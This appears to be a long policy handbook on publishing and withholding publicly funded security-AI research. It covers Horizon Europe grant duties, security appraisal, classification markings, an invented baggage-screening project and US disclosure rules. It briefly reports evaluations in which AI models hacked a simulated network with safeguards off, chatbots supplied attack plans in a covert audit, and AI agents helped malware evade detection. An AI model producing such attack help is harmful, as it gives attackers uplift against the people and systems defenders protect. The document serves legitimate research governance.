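# Publishing and communicating the results of publicly funded security-AI research

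## What security-AI research produces and why its publication is contested

Security-AI research covers artificial intelligence for policing, border control, cyber defence or national security, as well as the dangerous abilities of AI itself. Governments pay for much of it through grants, prize competitions and their own institutes, and they usually want the researchers they fund to report their findings. Reporting is harder here than in most publicly funded science because the readers may include the people police or cyber defenders are trying to stop. A paper on how software matches tattoos in photographs helps other engineers build such software, but a suspect may also learn from it what to cover up.

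### Four examples

STARLIGHT, a project funded by the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, built AI tools for police. Sheffield Hallam University's *STARLIGHT* describes a consortium of 52 partners from 18 European countries, with 15 law enforcement agencies (LEAs) taking part. The project ran from October 2021 to January 2026, according to VTT's *Sustainable Autonomy and Resilience for LEAs using AI against High priority Threats*. *Transparent, ethical AI tools making sense of massive and heterogeneous data*, an article in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, credits the project with more than 70 tools. One of them, the Dark Web Monitor, collects illicit content from hidden parts of the internet and sorts it for analysts.

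The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) reports that the government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025, giving more weight to security risks. Its roughly 100 staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. For the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and had AI models attack it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

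Auditors also do this kind of work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that its staff, in a covert test, had obtained workable attack plans from four popular chatbots.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair software flaws on their own. In the final, seven teams' systems analysed 54 million lines of code. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, of which the systems found 54 and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, in software that people use.

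### What the results reveal

Projects like these turn out six kinds of result.

| Result | Example | What disclosure can do for others | What harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method | STARLIGHT's work on tattoo matching | Other researchers can check and improve it | Offenders learn what the software looks for |
| A working tool | The flaw-finding systems from DARPA's competition | Defenders can run it at once | So can an attacker who could never have built it |
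| A dataset | STARLIGHT's images, audio, text and video | Outsiders can test a tool for errors and bias | It may expose the people in the data |
| A weakness in a deployed system | The 18 unplanted flaws | The owner can repair it, and users can protect themselves | Attackers can strike before the repair |
| A measured capability | The UK result on GPT-6.2 Astra | Defenders learn what to prepare for | Attackers learn which model is worth their time |
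| An ethics or rights assessment | Assessments by Europol, the EU police agency, of its AI tools | The people affected can contest the tool | Offenders may learn its limits and data sources |

A published method differs from a tool mainly in how much work it leaves to the reader, who still has to write the code, find data and get the system running. STARLIGHT handled the two differently. CORDIS's *Sustainable Autonomy and Resilience for LEAs using AI against High priority Threats* lists dozens of the project's publications, on subjects such as classifying dark-web images and spotting logos in surveillance video. The partners built a repository for the tools and datasets, which according to CORDIS was ready for police forces to use by month 30. DARPA, by contrast, has made all seven finalist systems available as open source, meaning that anyone may read, run and change the code. A plausible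 reason is that few people outside the police have a lawful need to match tattoos, while everyone who maintains software can use a program that finds flaws and writes the repairs.

A measured capability can mislead when people repeat the number without the test conditions, even though a number looks like the safest thing to publish. For its test, the UK institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result still shows a large jump in ability (the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing), but not that a member of the public could do the same to a real company with the public version.

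### Terms

Dissemination means making research results available to those who can use them, through papers, datasets, code or talks. Communication means telling the public, the press and policy makers about a project and what it found. DARPA disseminated the winning code by putting it online and communicated the result in a press release about the winners. A project can do a lot of one and little of the other. The public can read about the Dark Web Monitor but can't download it. CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap for Policing and Law Enforcement* lists a promotional pack with logos and stock text among the deliverables of another EU policing project (deliverables are the reports, datasets or tools a project has promised its funder).

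Misuse is the use of a research result for crime, terrorism, repression or another harmful purpose. The definition includes repression because states can misuse research too. For example, software that finds suspects in a crowd can also be used to find dissidents. Something is dual-use if it can serve both civil and military ends, or both helpful and harmful ones. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that defenders use generative AI to find vulnerabilities in source code, and that in June 2026 an attacker used AI agents to test malicious code against security products until it escaped detection. Nearly all security-AI research is dual-use, so the label alone is little help in deciding whether to publish.

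Uplift, the more useful idea, is the help that a publication gives an attacker beyond what was already available. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* applies the same comparison to AI models. It describes planned studies that compare how far less skilled people get with an AI model and how far similar people get with only the internet. A paper that repeats what any search engine returns has little uplift, however alarming its subject. But gathering scattered public facts into one usable whole can give uplift, which weakens the defence that a paper's contents were already public. GAO's chatbots supplied no new information, but they assembled known facts into a plan within hours, where a person might have needed weeks or months.

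Three kinds of restriction are easy to confuse. The state protects classified information by law under a formal secrecy level, and only the state can release it. EU grants use the marking "sensitive" for unclassified deliverables that may not be made public. Commercially confidential information belongs to a company, which protects it by contract or as a trade secret and can agree to its release. More than one restriction may apply to the same finding. A report on an unreleased AI model could contain both the developer's secrets and a threat assessment from an intelligence service, and the developer's consent would allow the release of only its own information.

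### The case for openness

The oldest argument for publication comes from military codes. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should cause no trouble even if the enemy steals it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the idea to modern computing in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They argue that a flaw exists whether or not anyone writes about it, so silence leaves it in place for the next attacker to find. Publication pushes the owner to repair it and teaches other designers what to avoid. They grant that hiding a design can slow an attacker, but they object to relying on it. They also cite a caveat from the security expert Bruce Schneier, that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix faults promptly. The argument is therefore weaker for a research prototype whose grant has run out, because there may be no one studying or maintaining its code.

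Openness also lets defenders act on results that are not about a specific flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Replication needs more than a headline result. DARPA's scoreboard shows which team won, but to explain why, *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, had to draw on source code, design documents, execution traces and talks with the organisers and finalists. Georgia Tech researchers worked on that analysis, and Georgia Tech was also part of the winning team, so it is important that outsiders can check the analysis against the same code.

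The public also has a claim to the results because it pays for the research. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency, public understanding and trust as the reasons for publishing test results. Voters and legislators cannot judge whether a programme was worth its cost if they see only its budget.

People a tool is used on have a stronger claim, since they did not choose it and often do not know it exists. Europol runs a system that takes in reports of child abuse images from the United States and passes them to national police. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* describes Europol's own assessment, which identified the risk that a false match could wrongly mark someone as an owner or distributor of such images. That person and their lawyer would need to know how the system errs to mount a defence.

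### The case for restraint

The plainest reason to delay publication is that attackers who read about a flaw before it is repaired can exploit it until the repair arrives. Although Hall and colleagues dislike secrecy, they report that security researchers generally prefer to disclose in stages. A project that withheld too much can also publish later, whereas nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. That favours delay when the harm is uncertain and large, but not permanent silence, which does more harm the longer the flaw stays open.

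Police forces worry about exposing their methods. Europol refused to release its data protection impact assessments, which describe how a system handles personal data and what could go wrong, because it said the details could give criminals an advantage. The worry is reasonable in principle, since an offender who knows a classifier's weak spots can exploit them. But the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU bodies, has repeatedly questioned the vagueness of Europol's reasons in preliminary findings, and noted that the agency had not explained how disclosure would concretely endanger its operations. If stated vaguely enough, the same argument could justify withholding any document a police force did not want to discuss.

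Privacy concerns are greatest for datasets. Training material for police tools can contain victims, suspects and passers-by who never agreed to appear in a research archive. By month 30, STARLIGHT had more than 130 datasets to manage, 23 of them new. Some of its researchers published a method for removing identity from face images while keeping the expressions. When such a method works well, a project can share data it would otherwise have to withhold.

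The arguments for publishing and for withholding conflict less often than the disputes suggest, because a reader who wants to check a claim and an attacker who wants to use it often need different parts of the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes openness about evidence from openness about capability, and draws a comparison with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side-effect data but keep the recipe for the drug secret. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to others than its exact values, which are also more sensitive. Evidence and capability are hardest to separate when the research concerns a weakness in a deployed system, because the most convincing proof of the weakness is a working attack.

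### Who decides

Several parties influence the decision to publish. The researchers know the result best, and their careers depend on publishing it. Their consortium partners may hold rights in the work, and with 52 partners there is nearly always someone with a reason to object. Police users know which details would reveal a method still in use, but they also have an interest in avoiding embarrassment. The funder sets conditions in the grant. A national security authority can classify information or advise against its release, and a journal can ask for changes or refuse a paper.

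The company whose product has the flaw is often the only one that can fix it, and it has the most to lose if the flaw becomes public. It may also control researchers' access to the product. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and relies on their goodwill. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has a reason to soften its criticism. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses agreements that would let a developer block all publication of the findings, provided that the purpose and dates of the assessment still became public.

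Official documents often don't specify how to balance these parties' interests. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policy makers, companies, international partners and the public, but let the institute decide what was appropriate. People whom a tool might misidentify usually have no say, and depend on data protection authorities, an ombudsman or a persistent journalist to raise their concerns.

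The decisions usually come in the same order. Grant terms and the law come first, since they settle some questions before there is a result. Within those limits, the researchers judge how much harm the result could do, then choose which version to release, to whom and when. If the result exposes a flaw, they warn whoever can repair it before they publish. If a government asks them to withhold a finding, they need to know whether the request is binding. After that, they have to explain the result to ministers, legislators and regulators, then to journalists and the public, and respond to requests for what they left out.

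## What Horizon Europe grants require projects to publish or withhold

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, succeeded the programme that paid for STARLIGHT. Each consortium signs a grant agreement based on a common model. Article 17 requires the partners to publicise the project and its results, and Article 13 requires them to keep sensitive and classified material confidential. A report's marking mainly determines which duty applies, and the partners and the Commission set most markings before the research begins.

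### The duty to publish

The European Commission's model grant agreement, *HE MGA* (2024), requires partners to promote the project to several audiences, including the media and the public. The Commission's guide to it, the *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025), adds that promotion must be more than occasional, that non-specialists must be able to follow the material, and that a large project must do more than a small one. A police AI consortium could not meet this duty by holding only closed workshops for officers.

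Anything the partners produce for these purposes, from a leaflet to a conference talk, must carry the EU emblem (the flag) and a statement that the EU funded the work. No other logo may be more prominent. It must also carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and that neither the EU nor the funding body is responsible for them, so the flag on a brochure for face-recognition software does not mean the EU endorses the software.

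The information must be accurate, and if later results disprove an earlier statement, such as an accuracy figure announced after an early test of an AI system, the partners must correct it at once. They must also inform the granting authority (the Commission or the EU agency that manages the grant) before any activity likely to attract national or international media coverage. Article 17 does not require the authority's consent to the activity.

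*Annex 5 Specific Rules*, the programme-specific part of the agreement, sets out the detailed rules on dissemination. The partners must disseminate their results "as soon as feasible" and in a publicly available format, unless intellectual property, security rules or legitimate interests prevent it. A partner that wants to publish must give the others at least 15 days' notice and enough information to assess the planned release. Any of them may object within 15 days, but must show that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests in the results or in the know-how it brought to the project. Publication must then wait until the partners have taken steps to protect those interests.

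A police force that merely dislikes a finding would not meet that test. But the annex does not specify who decides a disputed objection, so even a weak objection can make a paper miss its conference deadline unless the partners have agreed on a procedure.

Peer-reviewed articles must be free to read from the day they are published. Authors must deposit a copy in a trusted repository, normally under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text with credit. They must also list the data, software and other tools needed to check the conclusions. They generally have to describe these items but not share them, so a team can publish a detection method and state that the trained model exists but is restricted. Some funding calls also require projects to give access to people who want to validate a paper, with an exception for legitimate interests.

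The principle for data is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Partners open their data unless this would damage their legitimate interests or break another obligation, and they must justify any closed dataset in the project's data management plan. Even when a dataset is closed, its catalogue entry, including the description, authors and date, should be public as far as is safe.

Governments can still get access to results that a project withholds from the public. EU institutions may use the results free of charge to develop and monitor policy. In Cluster 3, the part of Horizon Europe that funds civil security research, national authorities of EU member states have the same right, under an agreement that sets confidentiality terms. An authority that asks for access must tell all the other national authorities. Journalists and the people on whom police might use a resulting tool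 have no equivalent right under the grant.

### The security appraisal

Article 20 of Regulation 2021/695, the law that established Horizon Europe, is the legal basis for security checks on proposals. *Security Appraisal* (Misiak, 2026), a briefing for applicants from the Commission's home affairs department (DG HOME), quotes three paragraphs of the article. Projects must comply with EU and national security rules, especially those on classified information. Proposals must include a security self-assessment "where appropriate", and the Commission or funding body must scrutinise proposals that raise security issues, again "where appropriate". These paragraphs list no forbidden subjects and set no threshold of harm, so much depends on the procedure that the Commission has built on them. But the Commission may at any time reject or terminate a project that breaks the security rules, according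 to *Security Appraisal Procedure* (2025), a DG HOME briefing for national advisers.

The appraisal starts with the applicants. Chondrogianni (2021), in *Security Appraisal Procedure*, lists the three main questions that every applicant to Horizon Europe must answer. Does the project involve classified information? Could someone misuse its results? Do national security restrictions or any other security issues apply? The question on misuse is the hardest for AI researchers, because they have to estimate who might use a result and for what. The answers must themselves stay at a general level, since a proposal may never contain classified information, as HaDEA's *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content* warns. (HaDEA is the EU agency that manages health and digital grants.)

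The Commission flags some topics as security-sensitive in its work programme, the document that sets out the funding calls. Misiak reports that it has flagged most Cluster 3 topics. Applicants under a flagged topic must complete a security section that lists the deliverables to restrict and who may see them. If their proposal scores well enough for funding, it goes straight to national experts for security scrutiny.

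Other proposals reach the experts only after two screenings. Staff of the granting authority pre-screen a proposal if the applicant answered yes to a security question, or if they spot an issue that the applicant missed, even when every answer was no. DG HOME then screens all of these proposals and decides which ones to send to the experts. An AI project outside Cluster 3, such as one on finding software flaws, may well take this route.

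In *Security Scrutiny and Classified Information in Horizon Europe proposals*, Martínez-Garcia puts the number of experts at 58. They come from EU member states and usually work for a national security authority or a ministry such as home affairs or justice. They assess whether a project will use or produce sensitive information and whether the applicants have dealt with it properly, then recommend safeguards. They do not re-evaluate the science or consider commercial secrets.

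How far reviewers look beyond secrets is less clear. Chondrogianni and Misiak both say the purpose of scrutiny is to prevent misuse, and give crime and terrorism as examples. The *Security Appraisal Procedure* briefing limits the scope to protecting EU classified information and excludes ethics and dual-use questions. Neither account mentions repression by states, and officials from security ministries may not be the most likely people to raise it. Passing scrutiny without comment therefore does not show that a project's tools are harmless to publish, or that export law allows the project to send them abroad.

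The scrutiny has three possible outcomes. If the experts find no security concern, the grant agreement needs no security section. If they find issues that the project can manage, they list requirements in their report, such as limiting who may read a deliverable, classifying it, or appointing security staff. Martínez-Garcia also mentions security training and changes to the scope of a work package. The requirements go into Annex 1 of the grant agreement, which makes them binding. If the experts conclude that the proposal is too sensitive to fund, the Commission rejects it. The reason may be the information itself, or that the applicants lack the skills, experience or authorisations to protect it, in which case a stronger consortium might succeed with a similar idea.

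All of this happens before anyone signs the grant agreement. The experts judge a plan in which many of the deliverables are only titles of reports that nobody will write for another two or three years, so each marking is a forecast of how sensitive a result will be. Some of these forecasts will be wrong in AI, because a model's abilities can surprise the people who trained it.

Misiak's March 2026 briefing for applicants described the same main steps as Chondrogianni's account of May 2021. However, flags apply to individual topics, so applicants for the last calls need to check the adopted work programme rather than a draft such as the June 2025 version of the European Commission's *Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025). Horizon Europe's successor will need its own legal basis, so Article 20 and the present markings may not carry over to grants from 2028.

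### The markings and who may see the material

The markings range from public (PU) through sensitive (SEN) to four levels of EU classified information. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) sets the legal tests for the classified levels.

| Marking | Test | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public (PU) | No reason to restrict | Anyone |
| Sensitive (SEN), for commercial or similar reasons | No formal harm test; covers trade secrets and inventions awaiting a patent, for example | Project participants who need it and have a duty of confidentiality; EU institutions |
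| Sensitive (SEN), for security reasons | No formal harm test; covers gaps in existing security systems, for example | The consortium, the granting authority, and approved outsiders with a need to know |
| RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED | Disclosure could be disadvantageous to the interests of the EU or a member state | Authorised people with a need to know, after a security briefing |
| CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL | Disclosure could harm their essential interests | The same, but each person also needs a security clearance |
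| SECRET UE/EU SECRET | Disclosure could seriously harm their essential interests | The same, with clearance to this level |
| TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET | Disclosure could cause exceptionally grave prejudice to their essential interests | No one in a Horizon Europe project, because the programme cannot fund such work |

SEN is the loosest category because the grant rules define it by example. Misiak's security examples include weaknesses in critical infrastructure, requirements for detection devices and police measures against terrorism. A cautious partner could fit almost any finding about a police tool under one of these headings, so it helps to record what harm each SEN marking is meant to prevent.

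Article 13 protects only material that someone has identified as sensitive in writing. The granting authority may use non-sensitive documents for its own publicity, including online, under a licence that the partners cannot revoke. If the partners forget to mark a sensitive document, its publication can therefore do permanent damage. The duty to keep marked material confidential lasts for the project and at least five years afterwards, and a partner can ask the authority to extend it. The duty ends early if the disclosing party releases the others from it, the information becomes public without a breach, or the law requires disclosure, as laws on access to documents sometimes do.

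SEN material restricted for security reasons has tighter rules. The European Commission's *Information on Security Issues* (2022), the template for a project's security section, includes a table listing these deliverables and who may have access to them. In principle nobody outside the consortium and the granting authority may read them, but the partners can add a specific group with a proven need, such as the border guards who will test a tool. Under *Annex 5 Specific Rules*, the partners need the granting authority's written approval before they disclose a security-restricted result. The annex sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so researchers who want to present such a result should ask well before they submit the abstract.

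The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure could do. Misiak's example for RESTRICTED is information that could make it harder to maintain the effectiveness or security of a state's forces. For CONFIDENTIAL, it is information that could damage that effectiveness or valuable security or intelligence operations, and for SECRET, it is information that could threaten life or seriously harm public order. A collection can need a higher level than any document in it. For example, ten reports on ten airports might each be RESTRICTED, but together they would show which airport is easiest to attack.

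Anyone who reads results classified CONFIDENTIAL or higher needs a personal security clearance, which follows an investigation by national authorities. Their organisation needs a facility clearance, which confirms that it can protect the material. EU rules do not require a personal clearance for RESTRICTED results, but national rules sometimes do, according to the European Commission's guide. Partners from outside the EU can see classified results only if their country has a security agreement with the EU. The Commission's template lists agreements with Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States, among others. A partner from a country without an agreement can still join the project and work on its unclassified parts.

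DG HOME says TOP SECRET work is excluded because it is too sensitive for the programme. The way the programme works suggests a fuller reason, which is that too many people could leak the material. A Horizon Europe project involves universities, companies and public bodies in several countries, and these partners must report to the EU, undergo audits and give it access to results. A single leak at this level could do exceptionally grave damage. A government that needs such research can commission it from a few cleared organisations.

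### Security staff and changes to a marking

A project that uses or produces classified information must appoint at least one project security officer with a suitable clearance. The officer makes sure that the partners follow the rules for handling this information, for example that only cleared staff open a CONFIDENTIAL file.

The project also needs a security advisory board. The experts may recommend one in other cases too. Under the European Commission's template, the board has an odd number of members, at least three, drawn from the future users of the results and from outside reviewers who know the security issues in the field. Members, who also need clearance, read the deliverables throughout the project, look for sensitive information and propose classification, declassification or other steps against misuse. The template doesn't require a member who represents the people on whom police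 will use the tool. A consortium that wants someone to argue for release should give that person one of the outside seats.

The board can propose a change to a deliverable's marking, but the partners must submit an amendment request to make it. DG HOME assesses the request with the project's EU officer and the board. The partners may alter the table of SEN deliverables or the list of classified ones only after the granting authority approves the change in writing. The template also allows them to divide a deliverable into parts with different classification levels, so a whole report need not be classified at the level its most dangerous chapter requires.

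Lowering or removing a classification also requires the consent of the originator, the authority under which the information was created. The Commission exercises the originator's rights over classified results of a Horizon Europe project, even though the researchers wrote the text and own the results. A university that considers its RESTRICTED report harmless must therefore persuade the Commission to remove the marking. This remains possible after the project ends. The *Security Appraisal Procedure* briefing lists the revision of deliverables from finished projects among DG HOME's tasks. But by then the consortium may have dissolved, and nobody may have the time or money to make the request. Partners who expect a result to lose its sensitivity should agree during the project who will make the request, and when.

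### An invented example: AI for baggage screening

The following project is invented. Two universities, a scanner manufacturer, a software company, two airports and a police bomb-disposal unit receive a three-year grant under a flagged Cluster 3 topic. They train an AI model to find weapons and explosives in X-ray scans of cabin bags. After the security scrutiny, their 20 deliverables have these markings:

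| No. | Deliverable | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Website and visual identity | PU |
| 2 | Dissemination and communication plan | PU |
| 3 | Data management plan | PU |
| 4 | Review of published research | PU |
| 5 | Ethics and fundamental rights assessment | PU |
| 6 | Method for generating artificial scans | PU |
| 7 | Artificial scans of harmless bags | PU |
| 8 | Software for labelling scans | PU |
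| 9 | Study of how screening staff respond to AI alerts | PU |
| 10 | False-alarm report | PU |
| 11 | Policy brief | PU |
| 12 | Final public report | PU |
| 13 | The two airports' checkpoint requirements | SEN (security) |
| 14 | Scans of bags with weapons and imitation explosives | SEN (security) |
| 15 | Trained detection model | SEN (security) |
| 16 | Alarm settings | SEN (security) |
| 17 | The prototype's detection rates by type of object | SEN (security) |
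| 18 | Business plan | SEN (commercial) |
| 19 | Threat scenarios based on real incidents | RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED |
| 20 | Weaknesses of scanners now in use at airports | CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL |

The subject alone would not justify any of the restrictions. Martínez-Garcia lists explosives and border security among sensitive subjects, but also lists types of result that tend to be sensitive, including specifications, assessments of threats, vulnerabilities or capabilities, and scenarios based on real incidents. The review of published research also covers explosives detection, but it gives an attacker little help.

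The false-alarm report (deliverable 10) is public. It gives the share of harmless bags that the model flags and the contents that most often cause the error, such as medical devices or dense food. These errors subject passengers to unnecessary searches, and an airport needs the figures to work out how many staff it would need for manual searches. A smuggler would learn what triggers an unnecessary search, which regular travellers can already partly work out. The report doesn't show which weapons get through. The partners leave out the alarm settings because these would make the figures more useful to someone planning to evade the system.

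The detection rates (deliverable 17) are SEN because they show which objects the prototype misses most often, which would help anyone planning to evade a future version. The partners do not propose classifying them, because the prototype is not yet in use at a checkpoint and the manufacturer will retrain it before any sale. They name the national aviation authority as an approved reader, since it would have to certify the product. The final public report can still give an average detection rate if the granting authority approves in writing, so outsiders have some basis for judging whether the project worked.

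The report on scanners in use (deliverable 20) describes weaknesses that someone could exploit now at every airport with the same equipment. It meets the test for CONFIDENTIAL because disclosure could damage the effectiveness of a valuable security operation. If the experts thought disclosure would directly threaten lives, they could choose SECRET. The bomb-disposal unit and the manufacturer hold the necessary clearances and write the report. One university designed some of the tests but has no facility clearance, so the partners list it as a "blind contributor", a participant that supplies material but may not see the finished deliverable. Its researchers cannot write a paper about the weaknesses, and they need to know that before they assign the topic to a doctoral student.

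Markings may have to change as results come in. Suppose the study of screening staff (deliverable 9), which was marked public, unexpectedly finds that employees at one of the airports have almost stopped checking bags that the software has cleared. Publishing this would reveal a gap in a working checkpoint, so the partners should hold the text back and ask the advisory board. The board might recommend publishing the general finding, which other airports need, and moving the details about that airport into deliverable 17. If the manufacturer later replaces all the scanners covered by deliverable 20, the partners can ask the Commission to declassify that deliverable.

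### Usual errors

Some partners mark deliverables by habit. A team used to police work might restrict all 20 deliverables of the baggage project because the subject is explosives. It would then need the granting authority's approval to show anyone its labelling software, and could hardly meet its duty to disseminate. A university team might mark everything public because its last project was about crop yields. Partners can avoid both mistakes by writing one sentence for each deliverable that says who could misuse which part of it, and how. That sentence identifies the part that needs protection, and if they cannot write one, they have no security reason to restrict the deliverable.

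Others confuse commercial with security reasons, an easy mistake because both lead to the marking SEN. The European Commission's template tells applicants to leave intellectual property and commercial secrets out of the security table. If the partners put their business plan (deliverable 18) in that table, the manufacturer would need the EU's written approval to show it to an investor. The reverse error is more dangerous. If the partners restricted the detection rates only as a trade secret, the manufacturer could later release the others from their duty to keep them secret, and the rates could appear in a sales brochure without any security check. A manufacturer may also cite security to hide poor detection rates for commercial reasons, so the advisory board should ask what an attacker would gain from each figure that the manufacturer wants to withhold.

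The word "confidential" causes confusion because it has had two meanings. In the previous research programme it marked what is now SEN, as Martínez-Garcia notes, while in EU security law CONFIDENTIAL is a classification level that requires clearances. If a partner writes it on a SEN report out of habit, colleagues may think they cannot open the file. SEREN5's *Horizon Europe Security Appraisal Process* (2024), a training session for applicants, included a slot on the difference between sensitive and classified information and also covered errors from past projects.

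Partners also try to restrict findings that one of them has already presented. Suppose a researcher showed some of the prototype's detection rates at a conference. If no restriction applied at the time, those figures are public and Article 13 no longer protects them. A SEN marking on the later report can still cover whatever the talk left out, so the partners should compare the slides with the draft and restrict only the remainder. If the researcher spoke without approval after the marking took effect, the talk was a breach, and the granting authority may reduce the grant. The figures also stay restricted, because the exception for public information covers only what became public without a breach. Partners must keep protecting classified results until the originator declassifies them, even if the slides are already online.

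## Contract clauses, export control and other legal limits on publication

A research team that has cleared a paper under its EU grant markings can still break the law by publishing it. Contracts, export rules, secrecy laws and data protection law each set separate limits, and approval under one does not count under the others. The United States is the easiest place to start because its government has a written policy that favours publication by default, with fairly precise rules on when that default stops applying.

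### The US default

In the early 1980s, officials in Washington worried that the Soviet Union was arming itself with American technology, and some wanted to control scientific papers and conversations as well as equipment. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies report by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that very little of the leaked technology came from universities or open scientific communication. The panel doubted that the Soviet military could gain much from American science in the near term, and noted that openness also gave Americans access to Soviet work.

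The National Academies panel recommended that the government consider classifying research that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. For a few grey areas, it proposed that the funding agency could read a manuscript at the same time as the publisher and have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

In National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985, the White House (1985) established that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". US rules define fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share without restriction. If national security requires control of federally funded work, agencies are to classify it. Each agency must decide whether to classify a project before awarding the money,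 and must review its awards periodically.

Most universities refuse classified work, as the Corson panel noted, so an agency that classifies a project may lose the people best able to do it. Deciding on classification before the work begins also lets researchers know in advance whether they can publish.

However, the directive's last sentence, which forbids other restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, makes an exception for those that US statutes provide for. An early critique, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, called this exception a loophole through which the administration could take back control. That was a fair reading, since export control rests on statutes, but a presidential directive could not have overridden an act of Congress anyway.

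NSDD-189 was still in use in mid-2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) concluded that the directive's principles largely govern federal research policy, and cited a 2024 review by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, which found them still valid. More direct evidence comes from the *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* of the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. The deviation's rules, dated 29 June 2026, still use NSDD-189 to decide which research a contractor may publish freely. The department revised Part 40 again in July, in *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), so contractors should rely on the wording in their own award.

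Recent US policy has mostly restricted who may take part in research. In January 2026 the Department of War barred companies on its list of Chinese military companies from receiving awards for fundamental research, and ordered work on automated vetting of researchers. The 2026 defence act extends limits on funding for research with certain foreign institutions, according to the university association AAU. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) includes similar measures while describing American research as open. Under these rules, a team can lose its grant because of a co-author's affiliation, but the rules don't restrict what a paper may contain.

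Biology is a partial exception. A July 2026 policy restricts two categories of life-science research according to their possible consequences (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). It does so by overseeing the research itself, without classifying it. AI researchers who plan laboratory experiments with pathogens, for example to test a model's advice, should check the policy before they start.

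### How a contract can remove the freedom to publish

NSDD-189 sets policy for federal agencies, but it does not stop a university from signing a contract with stricter terms. In defence work, the most important of these terms is clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's purchasing rules. Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts for the government, must include it when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be unsuitable for public release. The clause applies to procurement contracts, so it won't appear in an ordinary grant from a civilian science agency.

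Under DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), the contractor may not release any unclassified information about any part of the contract, or about any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. The medium makes no difference, so the ban covers a conference slide or a dataset as much as a paper. There are three exceptions:

- The contracting officer has approved the release in writing.
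- The information was already in the public domain.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, and it involves no "covered defense information", a category of unclassified information that the department protects.

A contractor who wants approval must say what it will release, in what medium and for what purpose, at least 10 business days before the planned date. The clause doesn't require the officer to answer by that date, and it sets no criteria for the decision. A researcher with a conference deadline therefore has little basis for contesting a late or negative answer.

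The third exception is much safer, because it removes the need to ask permission each time. The Department of Defense (2013) amended the clause to deal with the release of fundamental research. Under the current rules, the officer makes the determination when the project enters the statement of work, either before the award or in a later change to that statement. A team therefore can't simply ask the officer to relabel the work after getting an unexpectedly interesting result in its second year. The determination may cover the whole contract or only a specified part.

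Subcontractors need to be especially careful because the main contractor must pass a similar clause on to them, and they have to send their requests through the main contractor. Suppose a defence company hires a university to improve an AI system that detects network intruders. The company's own work is product development, but the university's part may well be fundamental research. Before it signs, the university should ask for a written determination that its part is fundamental research. Otherwise, a doctoral student may be unable to publish a thesis unless the company forwards the request for approval.

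#### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. In defence contracts, it includes technical information with a military or space application that is subject to limits on its release. The department marks technical documents with one of six distribution statements, which determine who may receive them:

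| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The defence department and its US contractors |
| E | The defence department only |
| F | Only those whom the responsible defence office approves |

Only Distribution Statement A permits publication. The other five correspond to controlled technical information, a kind of covered defense information. Contractors must keep this information on systems that meet federal security requirements and report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it.

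Under the clause, fundamental research "by definition cannot involve any covered defense information", so a project can lose its exemption by using a single controlled dataset. If the sponsor of the intrusion detector wants the university to use logs from military networks, the university could develop the method on public data and publish it in one project, and test it on the logs in another. The partners have to write this division into the statement of work. The drawback is that outsiders will see how well the method works on public data but not on the networks it was built for.

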